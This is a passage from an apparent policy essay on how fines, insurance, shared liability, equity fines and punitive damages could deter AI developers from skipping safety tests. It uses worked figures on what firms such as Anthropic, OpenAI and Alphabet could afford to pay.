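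But self-reporting can't replace audits, because firms confess only when they think they might be caught. With a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, the developer would accept a fine of $9.9 billion for confessing. If budget cuts reduced that chance to 1%, it would refuse to pay more than $1 billion. A firm may also stop checking for problems if it becomes liable for whatever it finds, a point Polinsky and Shavell credit to the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen. The law could require these checks and punish firms that skip them.

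Regulators also need a way to tell whether their detection works. In 1966, the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants for false labels on furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1.27 million plus overheads. Stigler complained that agencies used such figures to ask for more money, although the figures did not show how much enforcement was enough. A count of audited AI developers would have the same defect. Auditing a few developers at random and in depth would be more useful, because it would show how many violations the routine audits had missed.

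Even perfect detection cannot raise the expected penalty above what the developer owns. If the state caught every developer that skipped the tests, it could deter the $100 billion developer from skipping them for any gain below $100 billion. It could deter a developer worth $1 billion only if the gain was below $1 billion, even though the smaller company's model might be just as dangerous.

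## Measuring what an AI firm can pay

Anyone designing a penalty for an AI developer needs a figure for the wealth ceiling, w. The testing example used $100 billion only because it is a round number. For a real developer, estimates of w vary widely depending on whether one looks at its bank balance, share price, lenders or long-term contracts.

### Coffee's deterrence trap

In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) used the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the fine needed to deter a crime is more than the company can pay. In his example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of punishment. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be $1 million divided by 0.08, or $12.5 million, which the company doesn't have. The company is in the trap whenever its chance of punishment is below 10%, because the necessary fine is then more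 than $10 million.

A fine can stop an act only if p, the chance of punishment, is greater than g/w, the gain divided by the wealth ceiling. Coffee thought that p would often be too low, because people who buy a toxic product may never learn that it was toxic, while a company that hides a defect may save millions by avoiding a recall. In his example, a company gains $10 million and has a less than 10% chance of being punished, so the fine would have to be more than $100 million. He wrote that few companies, if any, could pay that.

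That last judgment is now out of date. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is $100 million about every 13 hours. But the trap depends on the ratio of gain to wealth, so a very rich company can still fall into it. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion gains $2 billion by skipping four weeks of tests. If the state punishes developers for skipping tests, a chance just above 0.11% of losing everything is enough to deter this one. If the state waits for a catastrophe, and skipping the tests makes one 0.1 percentage points more likely, the developer's expected loss is at most $1.75 billion. That is less than its gain, so it would skip the tests even if punishment after a catastrophe were certain.

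Coffee pointed out that the trap also weakens discipline inside the company. A firm that the state can't adequately penalise has little reason to watch its own employees closely.

### Cash, contracts and credit

Cash is the easiest part of w to measure. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its November share sales raised $119.5 billion before expenses, according to *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). Together, these come to about $250 billion. The company's own balance is probably lower, because existing shareholders also planned to sell shares in the offering and would keep the proceeds.

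OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $127 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025.

Others also have claims on this money. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, including $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. The contracts run for up to two decades, so Anthropic doesn't owe that sum today. If it failed, its suppliers could rent the computers to other customers, but they would claim any remaining losses.

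In an American liquidation, penalties rank behind ordinary debts. Suppose a failed developer has $250 billion left, owes suppliers and lenders $150 billion, and owes the victims of a disaster $125 billion in compensation. If none of these debts is secured, the suppliers, lenders and victims each get about 91 cents on the dollar, and a state that had imposed a fine on top of the compensation gets nothing. The owners still lose everything, so the threat of a fine may have deterred them as much as it could.

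In principle, a company can also borrow to pay a fine. Coffee doubted that banks would lend much to a recently convicted company, especially if victims were likely to sue and investigators might soon find more wrongdoing. Raising money can be hard even without a conviction. Forlini reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought. It expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion.

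Instalments, which Becker favoured, let a court collect from a firm's future income. Coffee objects that delay makes a payment worth less unless the court charges interest, and for a risky company the right rate is high. For a developer that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $125 billion fine paid without interest in ten equal instalments, one at the end of each year, would cost only about $77 billion in today's money.

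### Insurance

Insurance currently adds very little to the most an AI firm can pay. Anthropic expressed doubt in its filing about insurers' expertise and capacity, EconoTimes reported, and insurers seem to share the doubt. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the industry. For policies that protect directors and cover professional mistakes, W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion meant to reach almost any claim involving AI. Some older policies don't mention AI and may still pay.

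Specialist policies exist, but they cover small amounts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has offered up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by AI agents. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about a quarter of 1% of the damage in case one, the $125 billion infrastructure disaster.

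These insurance policies mostly help with compensation. Many American states don't allow insurers to pay criminal fines, so a developer would have to pay them itself. A law requiring much more insurance could change how much a developer can pay, as could other ways of raising that limit, but these depend on new legislation.

### What the share price measures

A company's market value, the total price of its shares, is a better guide than its cash to how much its owners can lose. A company worth $1.75 trillion could pay a $125 billion fine by selling new shares worth about 7% of the company, as long as investors still wanted them.

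Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion, but Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. The published values for December 3 differ even more. The French site ABC Bourse reported nearly $2.2 trillion in *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), and the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported $1.57 trillion in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026).

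Most of the gap comes from different share counts. Dividing each value by the share price quoted with it gives about 18 billion shares for the higher figures and about 13 billion for the lower ones. The extra shares are probably ones that employees and others have a right to receive but don't yet hold. Those people would also lose money if the company failed, so the higher figures, $1.75 trillion at the first close and about $2.2 trillion in early December, are closer to what is at stake.

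OpenAI has no share price, but EconoTimes reports that its latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion. Alphabet passed $4 trillion in January 2026. In November, ABC News listed Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia as the most valuable companies, with Nvidia at $3.6 trillion, which suggests that Alphabet had fallen below that. A cautious round figure for Alphabet is $3 trillion.

These values overstate what a court could raise. A share price is what buyers pay for the small fraction of a company that changes hands on a given day. Anthropic's share sales in November, which included the largest stock market debut on record, raised slightly less than $125 billion from buyers hoping to share in its growth. Investors asked to pay for a fine would get no growth in return. OpenAI's troubled $20 billion funding round is only 1.6% of the value it is claiming.

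The values also change too fast to write into a statute. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1. On the higher share count, that raised the ceiling by about $500 billion, four times the damage in case one.

### What a disaster leaves behind

If the state fines a developer only after a catastrophe, the developer may be able to pay much less by then. Customers may have left, regulators may have ordered its models offline, and its share price may have collapsed. Suppose its value falls 80%, from $1.75 trillion to $350 billion. Its owners would lose $1.4 trillion before any court ruled, and a fine could take at most the remaining $350 billion. The 80% is a guess, because no developer has been through such a disaster. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, would probably lose a smaller share of its value than a company that sells only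 AI.

The collapse is itself a deterrent, and unlike a fine, it can lower the share price of a developer that skips tests even if nobody traces the disaster to its model. According to Ortutay, Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its business even if its own models had not caused the harm. But the developer bears only its own part of the industry's losses and almost none of the victims', and its owners can never lose more from the collapse and the fine together than the company was worth.

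A penalty for skipping the tests applies while the company is still financially healthy. This is another reason, besides the much smaller fines needed, to prefer act-based penalties for the worst risks. The timing also matters because a developer that is already failing has little to lose from a fine and may be the most tempted to release a model early.

### The two disasters against the ceiling

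A developer can pay the formula's fine, h/p, only if the chance of punishment, p, is at least h/w, the harm divided by the wealth ceiling. The table shows this minimum for each company in case one, under three measures of w.

| Measure of w | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only ($250 billion, $130 billion, $127 billion) | 50% | 96% | 98% |
| Full value ($1.75 trillion, $1.25 trillion, $3 trillion) | 7% | 10% | 4% |
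| Value after an 80% fall | 36% | 50% | 21% |

At their full value, all three companies could therefore pay the fine for case one even if the chance of punishment were quite low. At the 31.5% chance in the earlier illustration, for example, the fine would be about $397 billion. After an 80% fall in value, only Alphabet could pay that. If strict liability raised that chance to about 57%, as in the same illustration, the fine would drop to about $220 billion, and all three could pay it even after the fall. Changing what victims have to prove can therefore determine whether a company can pay this fine.

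The margin is thinner if the harm is $200 billion, the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2024 prices. Anthropic's break-even chance of punishment rises to 11% at its full value and 57% after the fall in value. OpenAI's cash would no longer cover the harm even if punishment were certain.

Friedman wrote in October 2025 that no AI firm could probably cover damage on the scale of Katrina or the coronavirus pandemic alone. He was right about the pandemic, which did $16 trillion in damage, but his claim is too broad for Katrina, at least now. Investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so it could have paid a fine for case one only if p was above 68%. Fourteen months later, that threshold was 7%. AI firms can pay for some large harms, and for those a state can still use ordinary liability with a multiplier.

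The fine in case two is too large to pay even if punishment is certain. At the Department of Transportation's value per life, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion. Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion would cover 12% of that, and Apple, which ABC News lists as the most valuable company at $5.1 trillion, could cover 36%. The most deaths Anthropic's value could cover is about 123,000 if punishment were certain and about 62,000 if its chance were one half.

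### How much a court may take

The legal limit on a fine is usually far lower than the economic limit discussed so far, because legislatures cap most fines at amounts that a large developer would hardly notice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down.

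The European Union's AI Act ties its maximum fines to company size. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A higher maximum of 7% applies to a short list of banned uses, such as social scoring.

A general rule in American criminal law can allow much higher fines, up to twice the gain from a crime or twice the loss it caused, whichever is greater. The rule applies only to crimes, and breaking a civil safety rule isn't one. Prosecutors must also prove the size of the gain or loss to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge may decline to apply the rule if the calculation would drag out sentencing.

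The table applies these limits to a developer that gains $2 billion by skipping tests, assuming one violation and no disaster.

| Law | Largest fine | Chance of punishment needed to stop the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover at Anthropic's third-quarter pace | About $2 billion | 98% |
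| US criminal fine of twice the gain | $4 billion | Above 50% |

California could reach $2 billion only by proving 2,000 separate violations. The European figure is too high, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and 3% of a year's turnover at that pace would have been about $166 million. Because the company's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, a limit based on the previous year's turnover is small relative to its current revenue.

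In case one, the American rule would allow a fine of $250 billion, twice the loss. This caps the fine multiplier at 2, so the rule matches the formula only when the chance of punishment is at least one half. The rule does worse in case two because the statute counts "pecuniary" loss, meaning loss of money, and a court would probably not include the value of a statistical life. The maximum fine for a million deaths might then be based on medical bills, lost earnings and damaged property.

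Victims can still sue for compensation on top of these fines, and in a large disaster their claims could use up a developer's assets long before any of the fines did. The statutory limits on fines matter most when nobody has been hurt yet, which is also when an act-based penalty would have to work.

### Mercy for firms that cannot pay

American sentencing guidelines tell courts to reduce a company's fine if paying it would leave too little to compensate victims. Courts may also go below the normal range for a company that can't pay even in instalments, but only as far as needed to avoid "substantially jeopardizing" its survival. Similar guidance from 2019 lets federal prosecutors consider whether a fine would cause layoffs, product shortages or serious harm to competition. The European Commission is stricter in competition cases, lowering a fine for inability to pay only in exceptional circumstances,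 when the fine would ruin the company and make its assets worthless.

A rule that keeps the company in business lowers w. If Coffee's $10 million company needs $4 million to keep operating and the court leaves it that much, it can lose at most $6 million. Its chance of punishment must then exceed 17%, instead of 10%, for a fine to outweigh the $1 million gain.

Under the same American guidelines, if a company operated primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the court should set the fine high enough to take all its net assets, up to the statutory maximum. The drafters evidently had fraudulent businesses in mind. The rule would not cover an AI developer with millions of lawful users, however large the risks it had taken.

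### The Excessive Fines Clause

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash that he owned lawfully but had not declared, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four, because taking the whole sum would have been "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. His failure to report the cash had caused the government minimal harm.

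A fine of $250 billion for $125 billion of proven damage would probably survive that test. An act-based fine looks more vulnerable. A developer fined $20 billion for skipping tests, after which nothing went wrong, could argue that, like Bajakajian, it had broken only a procedural rule. The state's best reply is that Bajakajian's undeclared cash put nobody in danger, while skipping the tests added $10 billion of expected harm, and that the fine is double that amount because only half of such violators are punished. No court has had to decide whether a fine on an AI developer may count harm that didn't happen, or violators who were never caught. A legislature could improve the fine's chances of being upheld by stating in the statute how dangerous the omission is and how it calculated the amount.

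The Supreme Court applied the Excessive Fines Clause to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* in 2019, but it has not settled whether an offender's wealth matters or whether the clause protects companies. That same year, Colorado's supreme court held that wealth matters and that the clause does protect companies, in a case about $841,200 in fines on a motel operator that had lacked workers' compensation insurance. If other courts follow it, a fine that takes everything a company has, which is the theory's starting point for a catastrophe, would be the hardest kind to defend. The Constitution also limits punitive damages.

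### Who else pays when a fine ruins a firm

The case for using fines before prison rests on the assumption that a fine costs society almost nothing. That holds for a fine a company can pay out of profit, but it becomes doubtful as the fine approaches w. Coffee called the part of a corporate fine borne by people who did nothing wrong "overspill", and argued that judges hold back from heavy fines because of it.

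Shareholders would bear a fine first. Their loss is still only a transfer, but at Anthropic it would fall on people with little say in how the company behaves. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. A pension fund that bought ordinary shares in November could lose its whole investment over a release decision it had no power to stop.

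Other losses do use up resources and, unlike the fine, bring nothing to the treasury. Employees spend months looking for work, and those who aren't sought-after engineers may end up in worse jobs. Rijo reports that Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year. If its models went offline, those customers would have to rebuild whatever they had built on them, and suppliers would be left with data centres planned around one tenant.

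The size of these losses depends on what happens to the business. An American bankruptcy court can cancel the existing shares, give ownership to the creditors and keep the company running, so customers might notice very little. This works well for an airline, whose value is largely in its planes and routes. It may work less well for an AI developer, because many of its staff hold shares or promises of shares, and once those are worthless they have a strong reason to leave for a rival.

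A fine's cost to society also tends to jump at the point where the fine closes the firm. Suppose a developer can pay $300 billion and keep operating, but paying a further $50 billion would close it, costing employees, customers and suppliers $60 billion. The first $300 billion costs society almost nothing, and each dollar of the last $50 billion costs $1.20. For the executive in the earlier example, prison cost about $1.09 per dollar of deterrent. The comparison is rough, since different people would bear the two penalties, but it shows how prison could become the cheaper penalty while the developer still has money.

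Friedman raises two concerns specific to the AI industry. A failed developer's staff and assets might go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign rival, and its collapse could interrupt useful safety research. The second concern seems weak when the company has just caused a catastrophe. The first is serious, because creditors will want the highest price for a dangerous model, whoever offers it. A court would need to decide who may buy the model before setting a penalty that would bankrupt its developer.

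## Making money penalties reach further before using prison

When the right fine is more than a developer owns, the state can still increase deterrence with financial penalties. It can charge the developer for the risk it creates instead of the harm it causes, which takes far less money, or it can make other people pay as well. Under the fines-first rule, the state should try both before adding prison.

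### Charging for the risk itself

In Shavell's example of a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of harm, an offender needs $100 to pay a penalty for the act itself, but $1,000 to pay a penalty imposed only if the harm occurs. The difference grows as harms become larger and rarer. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. No company has $10 trillion, but the expected harm is only $1 billion, which Anthropic takes in every five or six days at its third-quarter pace. If developers were liable only after a disaster, one worth $1.75 trillion would expect to lose at most $175 million, and one worth $100 billion at most $10 million. A $1 billion charge for the release would make either developer face the full expected harm.

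If every developer must pay before release, the charge needs almost no fine multiplier, because the chance of paying is close to 1. If half of them could release models without paying, the state would have to penalize those it caught $2 billion each. The state should also avoid charging twice for the same harm. If the $1.75 trillion developer remained liable after a disaster and was certain to be held to account, the right charge before release would be $825 million.

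A startup worth $500 million couldn't pay $1 billion from its own assets, but investors would have a reason to supply the money if the release were worth more than $1 billion. If it were worth less, the expected harm would outweigh the gain. The payment is therefore less unfair to small companies than it looks.

### What the regulator has to know

The charge depends on the regulator's estimates of the harm and its probability. It should be $100 million at odds of 1 in 100,000 and $10 billion at odds of 1 in 1,000. There is no record of AI catastrophes to show which estimate is closer.

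The regulator also needs to know how much extra care by a developer lowers the probability. Suppose extra tests costing $300 million would halve the risk to 1 in 20,000. They would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to run them. The table shows what a developer worth $1.75 trillion would save by running them under three rules, assuming punishment after a disaster is certain.

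| Rule | Expected payment without the tests | Expected payment with the tests | Saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after a disaster | $175 million | $87.5 million | $87.5 million |
| Flat levy of $1 billion, replacing liability | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Charge equal to the expected harm | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

Only the last rule makes the tests worth $300 million to the developer. The flat levy might stop it from releasing the model if the release would earn less than $1 billion. But once the developer decides to release it, the levy gives it no reason to be careful, although the money could still compensate victims. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund similarly collects most of its money through a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout argues that such funds do nothing to reduce carelessness and make sense only alongside strict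 regulation.

Safety regulation, which penalises anyone who skips a required precaution, can have a similar effect without setting an exact price for the remaining risk. Shavell notes that safety, environmental and financial rules typically take this form. In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed a bill of this kind for AI. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

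The penalty still has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill, which would forbid developers to release a model without complying and fine violators at least $1 million a day. A developer that saved $2 billion by skipping four weeks of tests could pay the minimum fine for almost five and a half years before it lost money, so the fine may be too small to hurt the largest companies, though the article says it would. The ban would matter more than the minimum fine if a court could quickly order the model offline.

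### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A law can also require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might do. The developer pays an annual premium, and the insurer pays victims of a disaster, up to a limit. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this with car insurance, which nearly every American state requires. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars prevent them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurance would also help because the most successful AI developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks, and they will find an annual premium harder to ignore than a possible disaster.

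The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes several layers of money:

- The owners of each site buy $500 million of private insurance. For a site with one reactor, this costs about $1.1 million a year.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
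- If that may not be enough, the owners can owe up to 5% more.
- Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide further relief.

The layers the industry pays for total slightly more than $16 billion. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million, some of it to evacuated families for living expenses.

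Nuclear insurers also try to prevent accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells this liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the inspections. A plant can therefore save money by being safer. Insurance has to reward safety in this way if it is to deter carelessness as well as compensate victims.

Trout (2025) proposes that the few developers with the most advanced models each carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. He would not let a developer buy this cover from an insurer it owns itself, since it could then meet the requirement without an outsider checking its safety. From conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6 to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover and to offer little beyond $500 million. To fill the gap, he wants developers to form a mutual,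 an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government would force insurance companies to supply the cover jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, also argues for a mutual, which would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool research.

Trout thinks no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, which is 16% of the damage in case one, the $125 billion infrastructure disaster, and 0.2% of a $10 trillion harm. In the release example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying out $20 billion is an expected loss of $2 million for the insurer. Tests that halved the risk would therefore justify a premium discount of only about $1 million, far less than the $300 million they cost. An insurer would have more influence if it refused to cover the developer until the tests were done, because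 the developer couldn't legally operate without cover.

Trout came to doubt that inability to pay is the main problem insurance would solve. He doesn't think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share and on founders' overconfidence.

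The standard objection to insurance is moral hazard: people take less care when somebody else will pay. Insurers can counter this only if they can see how careful their customers are. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers often can't tell which models a business uses or whether its safeguards exist. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation software and other fields to propose fuller safety documentation, which would give insurers more to inspect.

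Even with better information, pricing would be difficult. Trout reports that the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell safer developers from riskier ones accurately enough. He replies that premiums based on a company's size would at least discourage it from releasing too much too quickly. A more basic difficulty, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), is that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

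The nuclear law also caps what plant owners must pay, and copying that cap for AI developers could weaken deterrence. In 2024, Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, and that having no cap would make insurance premiums unaffordable. He also wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay. A $200 billion cap no longer meets that condition for a developer worth $1.75 trillion, because it would protect almost nine-tenths of the company's value.

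### Making rivals pay the rest

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, other AI companies would pay whatever the developer responsible for a catastrophe could not. The second layer of nuclear insurance already works similarly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as the industry insuring itself, with every large reactor owing an equal share however safely it runs. Friedman would instead charge riskier companies more, judging risk from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These factors mostly measure a company's size, so the formula would also need to measure care in order to reward a developer for testing.

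Suppose a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm. It loses everything, as it would have anyway, and its rivals pay the other $900 billion. The developer's incentive to be careful hasn't changed, so any extra deterrence has to come from the rivals. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, a rival responsible for a fifth of the $900 billion has an expected liability of $180 million and would spend up to that much to prevent the disaster.

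Rivals might still do too little about safety. If a $300 million safety tool would remove the risk, it would be worth $900 million to five rivals together but only $180 million to each, so none would buy it alone. Friedman expects them to solve this by agreeing to share safety technology and submit to outside audits, and he suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law. The exemption would need narrow limits, since companies that meet to discuss delaying releases could also discuss prices.

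To limit moral hazard, Friedman would make the responsible developer use up all its own money before anyone else pays. He also considers having rivals pay earlier, as a loan, in case the developer's collapse would interrupt valuable safety work. A more serious objection is that rivals may not be able to see or stop what a reckless developer is doing. A company racing to release a model has good reason to hide its plans from competitors, and careful competitors would then pay for a disaster they could not have prevented.

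The scheme can raise no more than the industry is worth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are together worth about $6 trillion by the earlier estimates, enough to cover 60% of a $10 trillion harm. If the disaster cut their values by 80%, the remaining $1.2 trillion would cover 12%, and collecting it could bankrupt all three at once. The scheme also does nothing unless victims can first win against the responsible developer, as Friedman acknowledges.

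### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for losses that no private insurer will cover. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, and the government would cover the losses, with taxpayers making up any shortfall. Trout argues that taxpayers already bear this risk without being paid for it, because no government can credibly promise to abandon victims after a disaster.

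The fee is essentially the $1 billion charge from the release example, combined with a promise to compensate victims. It therefore deters only if it follows the risk closely. The government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants did not follow risk closely, because they depended only on each plant's maximum power output. An owner could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. Trout would tie AI fees to computing power, so the risk estimates would also have to distinguish between careful and careless developers of the same size.

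To get those estimates, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and also predicts what the other experts will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most others to be honest will earn the most by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and imposing heavy fines for collusion. Studies of the method have been encouraging, but he says it needs more testing. The method also can't produce knowledge that none of the experts has, which may be the larger problem for an unprecedented disaster.

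Because the state collects the fee before the training run, the fee could discourage developers from taking even a risk of human extinction. Trout would spend the money on safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that more developers supported.

### Fines paid in new shares

The measures so far bring in other people's money or reduce the amount the developer owes. Coffee's equity fine lets a court take more from the company itself without closing it. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) gives the example of a company worth $20 billion that owes a $4 billion fine. Instead of paying cash, it issues new shares to a fund for crime victims until the fund owns 20% of the company. If it had a billion shares worth $20 each, it would issue another 250 million, and each share would then be worth $16. The fund would gradually sell its shares to pay the victims.

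The existing owners lose $4 billion, just as they would from a cash fine, but the company keeps its cash and can go on paying its staff and suppliers. Coffee argues in *Rehabilitating Corporate Criminal Liability* that this avoids the harm to workers and creditors that makes judges reluctant to impose heavy cash fines. The equity fine therefore makes more of the company's value collectable in practice.

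An equity fine still can't take more than the company is worth, and the fund's shares lose value if the company does. So equity fines, like cash fines, would work better as penalties for skipping tests than as penalties after a disaster.

The main objection is that the fine falls on shareholders who did nothing wrong. Coffee replies that large institutions now own most of the shares in big American companies and have the power to replace managers who break the law. This reply is weaker for Anthropic, whose founders keep control. Coffee's claim that employees escape the penalty is also weaker for AI developers, because many of their employees hold shares.

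Scotland and Australia have studied equity fines and drafted legislation, but Coffee thought the United States was unlikely to follow. Making shareholders liable for more than they invested would raise the wealth ceiling itself, but it would mean giving up limited liability.

### New liability bills and the money behind them

By October 2026, American politicians were paying more attention to whom victims could sue than to whether a developer could pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, setting up disputes over who pays. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A House Democrat drafted a bill to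 make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The most detailed text is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Businesses that only use a model would be exempt from this liability, and developers could not shift their own liability to them by contract.

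Strict liability would raise the chance of punishment, which might be enough for harms that developers can afford, such as case one. It would add little to the money available for larger harms, because the bill would not require developers to buy insurance or prove that they could pay, and would not make passive investors and lenders liable. Each developer that helped build the harmful model could owe the full damages, so a rich company might have to pay for a poorer one that had modified its model. Unlike Friedman's scheme, the bill would not make unrelated rivals contribute.

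State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more if the harm involved critical infrastructure. A state could therefore seek a very large penalty in case one, but in case two, where a million people die without disruption to critical infrastructure, the limit would be $5 million per violation on top of compensation.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, argues that strict liability gives developers a "powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. In the release example, the $1.75 trillion developer would still have an incentive of at most $175 million to prevent an expected harm of $1 billion.

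An Illinois bill would do the opposite by protecting developers from lawsuits over some disasters, including ones with 100 or more deaths, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that met those conditions would not have to pay under the liability rules the bill covers, even if it had the money.

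CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal scheme, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents, to cover AI losses too large for private insurers. This would provide more money for compensation, but its purpose is to help businesses adopt AI, and a federal guarantee at a flat price would compensate victims without making developers more careful. CSIS also recommends licensing independent organisations to check companies' safeguards. If premiums depended on what those organisations found, the scheme could also encourage developers to take more care.

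## Charging for near misses through punitive damages

Setting an insurance premium or a charge before release requires estimating the danger of a model that has not yet hurt anyone. A court could instead wait for a small accident, study what went wrong, and make the developer pay for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. American courts could do this with punitive damages, which make a defendant pay more than the cost of the harm it did.

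### Damages above compensation

An article published by the Cato Institute gives the traditional rule, under which courts award punitive damages only for deliberate, outrageous or reckless wrongdoing.

Economists favour a different test. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal h/p, the harm divided by the probability of being held liable, and the punitive part is the amount above compensation. A company that was certain to pay compensation would owe no punitive damages, however badly it behaved.

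The law professor Calandrillo (2012) sees no good reason to require morally reprehensible conduct before awarding punitive damages, but he also warns that huge awards for merely offensive conduct can overdeter and raise prices.

Courts have not adopted the economists' test. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants strict liability for advanced AI, guesses that this is because many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval (AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). Punishing a company that wasn't careless would therefore seem wrong to them.

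### Craswell's criticism of the multiplier

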